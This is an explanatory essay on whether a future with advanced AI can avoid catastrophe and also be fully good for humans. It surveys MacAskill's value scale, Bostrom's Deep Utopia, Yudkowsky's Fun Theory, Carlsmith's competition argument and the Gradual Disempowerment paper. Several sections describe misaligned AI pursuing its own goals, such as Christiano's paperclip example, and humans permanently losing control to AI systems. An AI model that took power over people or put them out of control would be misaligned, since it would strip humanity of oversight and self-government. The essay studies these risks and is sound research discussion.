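# Can a future with advanced AI avoid catastrophe and also be fully good for humans?

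## What the question means and how a future can be scored

In a wide range of possible futures with advanced artificial intelligence (AI), humanity survives, perhaps in comfort, but permanently loses something of great value. People writing about AI often leave these futures out and consider only two long-run outcomes. Either AI causes a catastrophe that kills or permanently sidelines humanity, or people avoid the catastrophe and things go well. Researchers in AI safety, economics and moral philosophy disagree about how likely the in-between futures are, how bad they would be, and whether something much better is within reach. They disagree partly because they use "fully good" to mean different things.

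Would a future that falls between catastrophe and fully good count as a success? In one such future, several decades from now, nobody has died in an AI disaster. Everyone is rich by today's standards, most diseases have cures, and no one has to work. AI systems run the companies, laboratories, courts and armies, and make every important decision. Elections still take place, but the winners sign whatever their AI advisers give them, and if a majority of people wanted to take the decisions back, they would have no way to do it.

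People who work on AI consider both halves of the picture plausible. The announcement for the Foresight Institute's 2026 workshop *After AGI* summarizes forecasts by the heads of three leading AI companies: a century of biological progress in a decade (Dario Amodei of Anthropic), massive shared prosperity within a few years (Sam Altman of OpenAI), and an end to all disease (Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind). As for the loss of control, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, discussed on the Future of Life Institute Podcast how humans could lose their economic and political leverage without a sudden takeover, partly through the erosion of property rights.

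### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Writers define these terms slightly differently. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines AGI as having roughly the intelligence of the median human and describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats AGI as a family of related concepts and attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differing definitions. These differences matter less here, because the AI systems in the imagined future exceed all of these thresholds.

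An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what humans want, and misaligned if it tries to do something else. Humans may still get some of what they want from a future with misaligned AI. On the podcast AXRP (2021), alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an AI that wants a lot of paperclips in the long run while humanity wants human flourishing. The future is then some compromise between the two, which may be nearly all paperclips if the AI is much more competent than the humans.

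An existential catastrophe is extinction, or another event that leaves the future with almost none of its possible value. Under this definition, whether the imagined future is an existential catastrophe depends on what the AI systems do with their power. Its people have no say and cannot regain it, and the philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, lists permanent disempowerment next to extinction as a catastrophe to avoid. But his underlying test is the loss of nearly all value. In a summary of the same work, Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he counts disempowerment without extinction as a failure to survive when the superintelligence that takes over is "valueless".

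Aligned AI would not guarantee a good future either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that some problems arrive before aligned superintelligence does, and that some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. It therefore rejects the common "all or nothing" view that people will either fail to align AI and lose power for good, or succeed and then use AI to solve every other problem. Aligned AI could also serve a small group that uses it to take over. The systems in the imagined future might obey someone, or everyone might have willingly given them authority, but the people living under them would still have lost their say.

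### Three readings of "fully good for humans"

Christiano was asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast what a good world after AGI would look like. He replied that it was partly a question of "how good is good", since he sometimes has in mind the best achievable outcome and sometimes a likely one. "For humans" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the people who benefit or to the values used to judge the outcome, and together these ambiguities give the question at least three readings.

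"Good for humans" can mean good for the people alive at the time. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom works out a version restricted to people who exist now. He adds up their quality-adjusted years of life and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. On that accounting, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, because people now alive will die anyway without superintelligence. Bostrom does not present this as a full answer. In the paper's online version, he says that he set aside the impersonal perspective, which aims to minimise existential risk.

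The imagined future does extremely well on health, wealth and years of life. It does less well if having a say is part of a good life. Someone who wanted to help govern her country has lost a great deal, though the loss is small for someone who cares mainly about how her days feel.

The phrase can also mean good by human values, whoever is there to enjoy it. On this reading, the description of the imagined future is incomplete, because humans on Earth might use only a tiny fraction of the resources an advanced civilisation could reach, and the AI systems would decide what happens to the rest. If they use it to support beings who love each other, make art and find things out, the future scores well, even though most of those who enjoy it are not human. It scores badly if they turn the rest into paperclips, and the people on Earth may be just as rich and healthy in that case. A future with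 no humans could pass on this reading, although it would fail completely on the previous one.

Finally, "fully good" can mean as good as anything achievable. Judging a future by this standard requires knowing what else people could have had, as well as what that future is like. A comfortable life under AI rule would be close to the best achievable if the realistic alternatives were war and poverty. The same life would be a large missed opportunity, which its inhabitants might never notice, if people could have had the same wealth and kept control of their affairs, or could have built something far better that nobody has yet thought of.

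### A scale from extinction to the best feasible future

The third reading requires a way to measure how far a future falls short. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) propose one in their essay *No Easy Eutopia*. They give a value of 0 to extinction, meaning that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. They give a value of 1 to a best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well a very well-informed observer would expect things to go. That is roughly the best outcome in ten thousand, and it need not be perfect. They hold this benchmark fixed, so a change that improved everybody's prospects would not raise it.

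On this scale, a near-best future, also called a eutopia, has at least 0.9 of the value of a best feasible future, and a mostly-great future has at least 0.5. These thresholds are only for convenience. Moving from 0.45 to 0.55 crosses one of them but is worth exactly as much as moving from 0.1 to 0.2. Futures worse than extinction, such as ones full of suffering, score below 0.

Gambles fix the values in between. Take some future F and compare two prospects: F for certain, or a gamble with probability p of a best feasible future and extinction otherwise. As a note in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), the collected series, explains, one looks for the p at which the two prospects are equally good, and that p is the value of F:

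v(F) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Suppose someone gives the imagined future a value of 0.55, which counts as mostly great. A gamble with a 60% chance of a best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60. By their own score, they should prefer a 40% chance that everyone dies to a guarantee that everyone lives and is rich. Many people will find that hard to accept. They can only avoid this conclusion by raising the score to at least 0.6 or denying that their values work like this. A lower score would justify an even greater risk of extinction. If the imagined future is worth 0.1, a gamble with an 11% chance of the best future and an 89% chance of extinction is better.

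The conclusion is about which prospect is better, not what anyone is permitted to do. Another note in MacAskill's collection points out that a person can think the gamble more valuable and still think it very wrong to take such a risk on behalf of others.

A future's score also depends on the moral view, or mixture of views, used to produce it, so a score of 0.5 means little unless those values are stated. Moorhouse and MacAskill use invented numbers to score a happy, free and abundant society that never spreads beyond the solar system. It gets 0.0001 on a view where value keeps growing with scale, and 0.8 on each of two views where value has a ceiling. Someone who thinks the three views are equally likely might average the scores to get about 0.53 (the essay has 54%), and so judge the society about as good as a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill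 warn that this way of averaging is arbitrary and that other methods give very different answers.

The scale can be used to compare preventing catastrophe with improving the futures in which humanity survives. MacAskill calculates the expected value of the future as the chance of surviving this century multiplied by the value of the future if humanity survives. He illustrates this with an 80% chance of survival and a value of 0.1, which he says are close to his own views. Removing all risk of catastrophe would then add 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, which is 36 times as much. The ratio depends heavily on the guess of 0.1, and the calculation leaves out how hard either job would be. MacAskill considers this omission the strongest argument against his approach, and concludes only that the two kinds of work have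 roughly similar priority.

### Moral views that do not fit the scale

The numbers exist only for views that meet four conditions from standard expected utility theory. Of any two prospects, one must be better or both must be equally good. If A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. For any outcome ranked between a better one and a worse one, some gamble between those two must be exactly as good as the middle outcome. Adding the same extra possibility to two gambles must not reverse their order.

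Reasonable people reject some of these assumptions. Someone may hold that a life of ease under AI rule is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to a poorer life of self-government. On this view, there may be no fact about whether the imagined future is worth 0.4 or 0.7. Another person may think that no improvement to an already good world could justify any risk of extinction. Then no gamble is exactly as good as that world, and the method can't give it a number. Others reject the idea of impartial goodness and think that outcomes are only ever good for someone in particular. Moorhouse and MacAskill set such views aside without calling them unreasonable, and *Better Futures* acknowledges in its notes that full comparability is a very substantive assumption. This is a serious limit for the present question, because people report that they cannot rank options in cases like the trade between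 comfort and control.

The scale also measures outcomes, not how people arrived at them. MacAskill does not discuss whether a great future has to come about through a just or legitimate process, though for some people the lack of such a process is most of what is wrong with the imagined future. But using the scale does not require believing that only consequences matter in ethics, or that there are objective moral facts. Someone who doubts that there are such facts can read "the correct view" as the preferences she would have after ideal reflection.

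### Why researchers now study the question

Since 2025 a series of workshops has addressed the question. According to *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025), Duvenaud organised the first, held on 14 July 2025, with Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit. The organisers asked "which positive equilibria are stable, if any" (*Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*), where an equilibrium is an arrangement of society that would last. Joe Carlsmith spoke on whether good values can compete with ruthless ones. Morgan MacInnes argued from history that technological competition sometimes pushes states to reduce protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell disagreed, giving a game-theoretic argument that citizens' welfare can survive under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete.

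In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Duvenaud says he had hoped the event would make more people realise "there is still basically no plan or positive vision out there", but he came away worried that it would instead suggest experts had the situation in hand. He added that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible way for human interests to be respected after AGI. This is one organiser's judgement, though he made it after a day of listening to people try to propose such a way.

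*Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* announced a second workshop for 3 December 2025 in San Diego, with more economics. Its draft programme included Anton Korinek on the economics of transformative AI and Beren Millidge on when competition leads to recognisable values. For the third, in Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026, the organisers asked what good stable states people might hope to reach, which is close to this section's question. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* lists Christiano among the speakers, with a talk titled "A typical, reasonably-good future".

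Most answers fall into one of six positions. Some people think that even a safe and rich future would end much of what humans now value, including whole ways of life. Others expect competition to displace human values, because agents who care only about growth will outgrow agents who care about anything else. A third group would accept that loss if worthy successors, whether AI systems or altered humans, took over humanity's leading role. A fourth hopes, more modestly, that humans could securely keep a small share of the world's resources, whatever happens to the rest. Easygoing liberals think abundance and personal freedom would be enough to bring a future most of the way to the best possible one. Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree, arguing that only a few futures come close to the best and that a rich and free one could still fall far short.

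## The view that survival would still end much of what people value

Someone can expect humanity to survive advanced AI and still dread what comes after. Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, described this in a 2023 post, "The other side of the tidal wave". She guessed that AI had perhaps a 10–20% chance of causing human extinction in the coming decades. She felt more distressed than that risk alone would explain, because she found it hard to imagine life continuing normally even if humanity survived. Superhuman AI seemed likely to end or badly disrupt many things she likes, including writing, explaining things to people, pride in skills, learning, making things, working out how to achieve something, friendships in which each person can be of some use to the other, and being able to tell easily what is conscious.

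Grace makes three claims that people can accept or reject separately. She thinks these goods will probably disappear, doesn't trust that their replacements will be good, or good for humans, and doubts that anyone could reverse the change. Losing a good is not always a tragedy. Adults lose most of the pleasures of childhood, and few mind, because other things take their place. A bad replacement also matters less if people can notice the mistake and go back. The future is bittersweet, meaning that humans survive but suffer a serious and permanent loss, only if all three claims hold.

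The goods on her list are vulnerable in different ways. A person can keep making pots whatever machines can do, but her usefulness to a friend depends on what other help the friend can get. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the podcast Clearer Thinking, gives an example in *The path to utopia* (Greenberg, 2024), an interview with Nick Bostrom. A friend told him that she still preferred talking to him about her problems over talking to an AI, but that she didn't feel that way about all her friends. He wondered whether she would still prefer him a year later.

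Grace's readers disagreed about how bad this would be. One wrote that a future in which every human skill slowly becomes a commodity seemed in many ways worse than dying suddenly. Another shared her apprehension but would still choose a world like a grand theme park over the present one, and certainly over extinction. In a reply, Grace said it felt like a warning sign for very powerful processes to replace everything in people's lives while they are trying not to die. She thought people would be far less relaxed about even a smaller change, such as being forced to move to New York City, if they pictured it up close, though the reader she was answering said he might enjoy New York.

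### When effort stops being necessary

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers a more extreme version of the worry. He assumes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well, and asks what would be left for them to do. Machines would first make jobs unnecessary, which he calls shallow redundancy. AI would do the work better and more cheaply, except perhaps in a few jobs that customers want a conscious being to do.

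Past growth in wealth is a poor guide to this stage. John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that people would become four to eight times richer within a hundred years and would scarcely need to work. Bostrom tells Greenberg that people now work perhaps 25% less and have spent most of the gains on consumption, including competition for status. Growth cannot satisfy two billionaires who both want the world's largest yacht. But people who want more money will not be able to earn it by working if nobody will pay for human labour.

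Bostrom thinks a culture of leisure could deal with the loss of jobs. Schools and communities would prepare people for hobbies, art, sport, nature and conversation instead of employment. In a review of Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) finds this discussion persuasive and notes that Bostrom considers the loss of jobs a relatively superficial problem.

The harder problem is what Bostrom calls deep redundancy, where effort becomes unnecessary outside work too. Tiny robots could condition a person's body while she sleeps, so she would not need to exercise. AI could edit her brain to add a language or a skill, so she would not need to study. Gardening, shopping and collecting antiques would also lose much of their point if a machine could supply the result at once. Bostrom describes purpose as a worthwhile aim that takes effort over time and draws on a person's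 abilities. Under deep redundancy, almost every such aim would have a shortcut. He compares necessity to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together, and asks whether people would still have any shape without it.

Parenting is a particularly uncomfortable case. Arena's *A Solved World*, another review, describes Bostrom's example of an AI nanny that is emotionally responsive, enriching, and flawed in all the right ways. If children really did better with the nanny, a father who insisted on raising his own daughter would be doing her some harm, whereas someone who insists on climbing a hill on foot does no such harm to anyone else. This matters for several replies to Grace, because people can much more easily choose to keep a difficulty that burdens only themselves than one that burdens a child, a patient or a friend.

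Deep redundancy could be years or millennia away, according to The Independent. Some of Grace's losses could come sooner, because an AI that explains things better than she does could make her explanations unnecessary without editing anyone's brain.

### What Bostrom thinks would remain

Bostrom is optimistic about life in such a world, though he tells Greenberg that it might require people to give up or fundamentally rethink some values. He begins with pleasure, which he calls intellectually uninteresting but possibly the most important thing. He would then add rich experience, so that people take pleasure in beauty, truth or goodness rather than just lie in a dark room feeling wonderful.

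People could become active again by adopting artificial purposes. A golfer adopts the arbitrary goal of getting a ball into 18 holes and accepts that she may only use a club. Carrying the ball to each hole would be easier, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. People in a solved world could likewise adopt goals that rule out asking an AI for the result.

Some purposes might be less arbitrary, because people want things from one another that only the other person can provide. If Ann cares about Ben's preferences and Ben wants her to do something herself, having a robot do it won't satisfy him. Bostrom thinks ordinary life is full of subtler cases, such as traditions that people can't keep up by having machines perform the rituals. Greenberg's example is a wedding speech, which may disappoint the couple if their friend had an AI write it, even if it is very good.

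Lastly, Bostrom expects people to notice reasons for acting that more urgent ones now hide. Honouring ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape seems minor while others are starving, but it might reasonably take up much more of a person's attention once nobody is starving.

These suggestions have not convinced all of his sympathetic readers. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander finds it a little gimmicky for one person to promise to be sad unless another climbs Everest. The promise gives the climber a way to make a difference, but only because somebody created the need on purpose. He thinks a more natural example is a World Cup that a whole community cares about. He also doubts that he could write a story about people in such a world whose lives readers would recognise as happy and meaningful.

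Hammerton identifies a more basic gap. On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life requires orienting oneself towards the good in a way that produces value, so someone whose efforts make no difference can't have one. Bostrom answers that loving and appreciating the good might be enough, and develops a theory of meaning on which it can be. But he doesn't systematically defend this theory against its rivals, and he doesn't explain how much pleasure would make up for how much lost meaning, so nobody can work out whether the exchange is a good one. Bostrom gives reasons to doubt that the replacements would be worse, but concedes much of Grace's claim that familiar goods would go. He sets aside the political and technical problems of reaching such a future, so he does little in the book to answer her worry about reversibility.

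### The comparison with the industrial revolution

One of Grace's readers suspected status quo bias, a preference for existing arrangements merely because they exist. He wrote that replacing "AI" with "industrial revolution" in her post would hardly change its meaning, and that most people would rather live today than in the Middle Ages. Bostrom also has little patience with attachment to the status quo. Bayesian Investor's review *Deep Utopia* (2024) quotes a footnote in which Bostrom imagines an advanced civilisation arriving on Earth and declaring that the most important thing is to preserve the ecosystem, including its predators.

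The comparison is a reply to Grace's claim about replacements. In that case, whole ways of life disappeared, but what followed was, on the whole, much better. The reply carries some weight, since someone in 1750 could have written a similar list of threatened goods and would have had great trouble imagining antibiotics or cheap books.

The comparison with industrialisation has at least two problems. First, industrialisation made some skills obsolete, but factories, offices and armies still needed a great many people, increasingly with an education. Grace is worried about a technology that could do the new jobs as well as the old ones. Second, the gains reached later generations more reliably than the people who lived through the change. Another reader pointed to peasants who starved after powerful landowners built factories on their fields.

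It is also hard to judge whether a changed world is good, because people shaped by a change tend to approve of it whether or not it was good. Their approval is some evidence, but less than it first appears. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, argues in *31 Laws of Fun* (Yudkowsky, 2009) that Benjamin Franklin would be horrified by parts of the modern world because the world has improved since his time. A commenter asked how anyone knows this, since Franklin might be horrified because some things now are horrifying.

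Pointing out status quo bias doesn't address the worry that a change may be irreversible. Caution delays people and may gain them little if they can try a new way of life and then return to the old one. But if they can't return, keeping the old way available is valuable even if it isn't better.

### Difficulties that people choose

Fun Theory is Yudkowsky's attempt to describe a world in which people would want to live for a very long time. *High Challenge* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts with a prediction that machines will do all the work and people will play computer games instead. Games contain difficult tasks, so somebody will write programs to help with them. Since one programmer would then be undoing another's work, it would save effort to make the games easy from the start. The end result is a screen that permanently reads "YOU WIN". Yudkowsky concludes that people should aim at "removing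 low-quality work to make way for high-quality work" instead of hoping to get rid of work altogether.

Yudkowsky thinks it is sometimes better to skip the effort. If a researcher has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer and an alien superintelligence offers her one for thirty dollars, she should take it, because the patients matter more than her enjoyment of the problem. But curing cancer can't occupy anyone forever, so for the long run he wants activities that are good to pursue as well as to complete, such as a race in which the other runners are real, the outcome is open, and each person relies on her own skill and willpower.

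In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky adds rules for the surrounding world. People should do interesting things with their own minds and bodies, or with tools they understand. Their choices should have lasting consequences, since even a long series of excellent games does not make a life story. And they should not have to share a playing field with vastly superior minds. Living space is abundant and money is irrelevant in the Culture, the fictional civilisation he discusses in *Amputation of Destiny* (Yudkowsky, 2008), but he still counts it among the worlds where superior beings displace humans as the main characters.

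If people could build a world like this, many of the goods on Grace's list would not have to end. AI would remove the drudgery and leave learning, skill and discovery alone. So Fun Theory is an answer to both her claim that the goods will end and her claim about replacements, provided that someone with enough power follows the rules. Yudkowsky leaves satisfying all the rules at once as an exercise for the reader. Grace's distrust is largely about whether the forces that remake people's lives would be directed toward anything like this.

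Chosen difficulty may also feel false when people could just ask for the answer. Another of Grace's readers wrote that she values learning and curiosity because they involve grappling with the unknown, and that something feels corrupted if the technology beside her could make it all easier. A gamer who commented on *High Challenge* described a similar disappointment, observing that people call an extremely efficient method an invention in the real world but cheating in a game.

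Yudkowsky concedes much of this. He argues in *Harmful Options* (Yudkowsky, 2008) that extra options can hurt humans, although they should never hurt a rational agent, who can ignore them. A way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real to people even if they never take it, and refusing a strong temptation every day for a whole life is hard, unpleasant work.

How strong the objection is depends on what a person values about the effort. Climbers still take pride in Everest although, as Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten, a helicopter could take them up. Most of what students learn has always been available from a teacher or a book, yet people still learn Latin. A scientist who wants to be the first person to understand something would lose much more, because no rule she sets for herself can change the fact that the answer is already known.

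Alexander worries that knowledge could spoil sport too. If a computer could predict exactly how much each person would lift after a given training programme, a weightlifting contest would mostly show who had missed a session. He prefers zones without the technology, an idea that Bostrom mentions only briefly. A climber who fell into a crevasse there could die. Such zones would remove the visible shortcut, but somebody would have to decide whether to rescue a climber who changed her mind once she was in danger.

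### Evidence from chess and lotteries

Chess offers a partial test of whether people give up an activity once machines surpass them. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match, and programs that run on an ordinary phone later became stronger than any human. People kept playing, and in December 2022 Chess.com announced that it had passed 100 million members. That figure is for accounts, not active players, and a pandemic and a popular television drama had recently drawn people to the game, so it doesn't show that strong machines made chess more popular. It does show that people stayed interested in chess even though anyone can look up the best move in seconds.

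The survival of chess is good evidence against the general claim that difficulty becomes worthless when a shortcut exists. Chess players keep the shortcut out by banning computer help during games and trying to catch those who use it. But nobody ever needed a chess move the way a patient needs a diagnosis. The example therefore supports Bostrom's hopes for artificial purpose but has very little bearing on Grace's wish to be useful. Today's players also have jobs, families and other places where their efforts count, and they might feel differently about games if games were all they had.

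Research on Swedish lottery players bears more directly on the need to work, and chance decided who received the money. David Cesarini and colleagues found in 2017 that winners reduced their yearly earnings by only about 1% of the prize. Someone who won a million kronor would earn roughly 10,000 kronor less a year, so they would usually keep working. In a 2020 study, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and Cesarini surveyed players 5 to 22 years after a draw and compared winners of large prizes with matched players. The winners were more satisfied with their lives for more than a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller.

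On average, the winners were not worse off for having less need to earn money. The results are only weak evidence about a world without jobs, because the winners chose how much to work and employers still wanted them. The surveys also measured how people felt about their lives, and someone who agrees with Metz could reply that a life may be satisfying without being meaningful.

### Living apart, or wanting different things

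If the trouble is the presence of AI, some people could live without it. A friend of one of Grace's readers suggested that AI could pursue its own projects elsewhere while humans led fairly normal lives, except that death would be a choice and AI would occasionally help with hard coordination problems. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines a future community like the Amish, whose members would do heavy farm labour and go hungry if the corn did not grow.

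This is a reply to the claim that these goods will be lost, since at least some people could keep them. It would also help with irreversibility if the communities lasted and outsiders could join them, though a secure right to enter and leave raises its own problems. But the old way of life would continue only by permission. Another of Grace's readers pictured groups that changed at different speeds, with AI guarding the boundaries between them. The slower groups would then depend on a power they could neither match nor check. Farming because the family needs food also differs from farming because one has chosen a life in which one needs it, although children who grow up in such a community might not feel the difference.

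People could instead change themselves. One reader asked why, if technology can rewire a brain, an unhappy person couldn't become someone who fully enjoys the new world. Bostrom more mildly suggests to Greenberg that people who look down on a life of pleasure might easily change their minds if they could sample the pleasures on offer. Changing people's desires would answer the complaint that the replacements are worse, at least from the changed person's point of view, but it would not bring back anything that had been lost.

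In *High Challenge*, Yudkowsky rejects the more radical version because he, as a human, does not wish to become a happy blob. He does not object to all change, and in *31 Laws of Fun* he recommends altering the environment before altering minds, and preferring small mental changes to large ones. One commenter on *High Challenge* remarked that people who had experienced perfect bliss would never want it to stop. Another replied that most people wouldn't object either if someone replaced their brain with a slab of jelly. Contentment after such a change can't show that the change was good, and it also removes the motive to undo it. Of all the replies to Grace, this one adds the most to her fear of irreversibility.

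Moving slowly would address that fear more directly. One of her readers proposed that people stop death and pain first, then take their time over everything else. He acknowledged that people would be tempted to cheat. A person who secretly asked for 20 extra IQ points, or for a mind that runs ten times faster, would keep most of the pleasures of ordinary life and gain an advantage over everyone who kept to the agreement.

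## The view that competition will leave human values behind

Some people who write about AI fear that, over the long run, those who trade away beauty, leisure or kindness for power will keep gaining power, until those who refuse the trade no longer have any influence. The temptation to cheat on a slow transition is a small case of this problem. Joe Carlsmith, then a research analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to make the fear precise in a July 2025 talk, "Can goodness compete?"

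Carlsmith uses "goodness" to mean, roughly, the things that people worry competition would erode, such as consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak. A demanding employer may cut holidays because they cost money. Strong enough competition could eliminate consciousness for the same reason, if unconscious workers were cheaper. Carlsmith is interested in the very long run, and he assumes that a good future needs at least some powerful agents who are trying to make things good.

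### Why human values could outlast human labour

Carlsmith thinks humans can't compete as workers, because once technology is advanced enough, a biological human will almost never be the most efficient way to get a job done. He is unimpressed by the reply that people will always want human priests and poets, because it assumes the customers are humans who still have money.

Human values might still be competitive. Carlsmith distinguishes labour from the values that direct it and from the things valued. When parents hire a guard to protect their child, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' concern directs it, and the child is what they value. Today one person often fills all three roles, since most people work to support themselves. After AGI, the labour could come from AI instead. Each person might have an AI assistant that earns money, and fights if necessary, as efficiently as any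 rival's assistant, then gives her the proceeds to spend on whatever she cares about.

Carlsmith finds this picture strange and doubts several of its assumptions. But the picture is useful because it removes two familiar reasons why good values might lose: human labour is weak, and people may struggle to build AI that pursues what they want. Any remaining disadvantage must come from the values themselves. For instance, refusing to lie limits what an AI can do for its owner, even if the AI understands the rule perfectly and follows it without effort.

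### Races that agreement can stop, and contests that it can't

Some competition leaves everybody worse off. Two countries may build huge arsenals out of fear of each other, although both would rather keep small ones and spend the money elsewhere. Similarly, several future civilisations might race to colonise the universe and use enormous resources to arrive first, although all of them would prefer to go slower. The solution is an agreement that each side can trust the others to keep. Such agreements are hard to reach, but nobody has a reason to want the race itself. Carlsmith hopes that better technology will make commitments more credible.

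Agreement fails when one side wants what the others regard as waste. Carlsmith explains this using an idea from Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever their rivals do. The name comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes prove that her opponent has no winning strategy by showing that she could have used it first. A utilitarian and a rival AI that wants paperclips both need resources, so they can gather them in exactly the same way. They differ only at the end, when the utilitarian makes happy beings and the AI makes paperclips.

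The assumption fails most clearly when the competitors are power-maximisers, agents that value growth and control for their own sake. Carlsmith called them "locusts" but came to regret the word during the talk. Suppose that burning a galaxy would let a coloniser reach the next one 1% faster. The AI that wants paperclips would refuse, because it needs the galaxy to make paperclips, and it would willingly sign a treaty under which nobody burns galaxies. A power-maximiser has no reason to sign. It also likes building weapons, so its neighbours can't negotiate an end to an arms race with it.

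Moral constraints are a more familiar handicap, as when one side is willing to lie, cheat and steal and the other isn't. The most effective strategy may also do great harm. If winning takes tyranny or exploitation, a good agent that copies the strategy loses much of what it was fighting for. Carlsmith points out that the success of liberal societies over dictatorships, which some people find reassuring, provides only a century or so of evidence and covers very few of the political strategies that might be possible. MacInnes argues that competition can erode citizens' protections for a similar reason. A society's institutions affect both the welfare of its people and its ability to compete, so competition selects among institutions. Schaeffer, who was in the audience, couldn't decide whether this argument was full of platitudes or clearly wrong.

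Good agents may also have to protect frail human bodies, which gives their enemies an easy target. They may care what their descendants and copies will value, and so spend time and money checking. An agent that doesn't care can redesign its mind, copy itself and send out colonies without any checks. Some values may also be easier to persuade others to adopt. An agent that never asks whether its strategy is monstrous will often act sooner than one that does.

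One commenter on Christiano's essay raised a problem that even an agent with the right values and no scruples would face. An AI that defers to its owner's wishes may inherit her mistakes, while a rival AI plans freely for the long term. The owner may not even understand the strategy she is supposed to copy. Christiano replied that he meant broad wishes, such as gaining flexible influence and staying in control of it, which leave the AI free to work out how to fulfil them. He agreed that people might still hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

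Carlsmith admits that his argument is slightly unfair, because he gets to choose the rival. It would be astonishing if good values could match every possible competitor, but many of those competitors may never exist. A rival with scruples or frail bodies would have no advantage over others who share those weaknesses. There is also no single ranking of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. He still expects a steady pull towards maximising power, because an agent that starts to value money or territory for its own sake may gain a slight edge long before that becomes all it values.

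### How much a slight edge is worth

The importance of a slight edge depends on how long the competition lasts. As an illustration, with invented numbers, take two groups that start with equal resources. The first reinvests everything and grows by 5% a year. The second grows by 3%, because it spends part of its income on what it values. After t years, the second group's share of all resources is

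share = 1 / (1 + (1.05 / 1.03)^t)

| Years | First group's resources compared with the second's | Second group's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.6 times | 28% |
| 100 | 6.8 times | 13% |
| 200 | 47 times | 2% |
| 500 | 15,000 times | 0.007% |

The second group never becomes poor. After 500 years it has about 2.6 million times what it began with, and its members may be delighted. But they have almost no influence over what happens to everything else, and they would be in serious trouble if the first group ever wanted what they have.

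No economy can grow by 5% a year forever, so the outcome depends heavily on when growth stops. Suppose that after 50 years every reachable resource has an owner, and that owners can easily hold on to what they have. Competition then ends, and the second group keeps its 28%. It would end up with half if it instead copied the first group, growing at 5% for those 50 years and only then spending on what it values. This is the best case for strategy-stealing, though people who live and die during the 50 years of saving would miss the benefits. If competition never ends, the plan fails because the group never reaches the point where it can start spending.

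Ease of defence matters just as much. Suppose the first group uses its entire 72% to attack. If defenders need only a tenth of the resources that attackers use, the second group can protect itself with about 7% of all resources and have around 20% left for other purposes. It loses if defence takes as many resources as attack.

A forum commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defence would be easy in space, because attackers would have to use so many resources to travel so far. The commenter concluded that leaving power-maximisers entirely alone would lose roughly 20% of the future's value in expectation. This assumes that nothing is lost if defence is easy and everything is lost if it is difficult. In the example above, the second group has lost ground before defence becomes relevant, so easy defence does not by itself bring the loss down to 20%.

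The discussion under the talk also gives reasons to doubt the 80%. The most efficient large structures in space might be easy targets because they couldn't dodge. The same commenter put the chance that an advanced agent could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached, at perhaps 40%. A small group with that ability could threaten everyone, even those with well-defended borders. Carlsmith said people often tell him they are confident that space warfare will favour defenders, and he seemed surprised by their confidence.

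### When institutions no longer need people

In Carlsmith's picture, AI labour continues to serve human values. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how it could stop doing so without any AI system plotting to take over. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

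A shopper can buy coffee because growers, drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money mainly because someone pays for her work. Wages make up about 60% of the American economy, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI does the work, workers lose their wages, and businesses have less reason to make what workers want. A company that insists on having humans make decisions will tend to lose to one that lets AI make them. The change may begin early, because people have less reason to train for a job that AI might soon do, and their lack of training makes replacing them more attractive.

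States also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments funded by oil already depend less on their citizens' consent, because they don't rely on taxing them. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines as police would depend on its citizens even less, and it could also predict and prevent protests.

Kulveit and colleagues compare cultural beliefs and practices to organisms that need human hosts. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which limits how much damage it can do. If AI systems could create ideas and spread them among themselves, that limit would weaken. People might also spend much of their time with AI friends, teachers and partners, and have less influence over one another.

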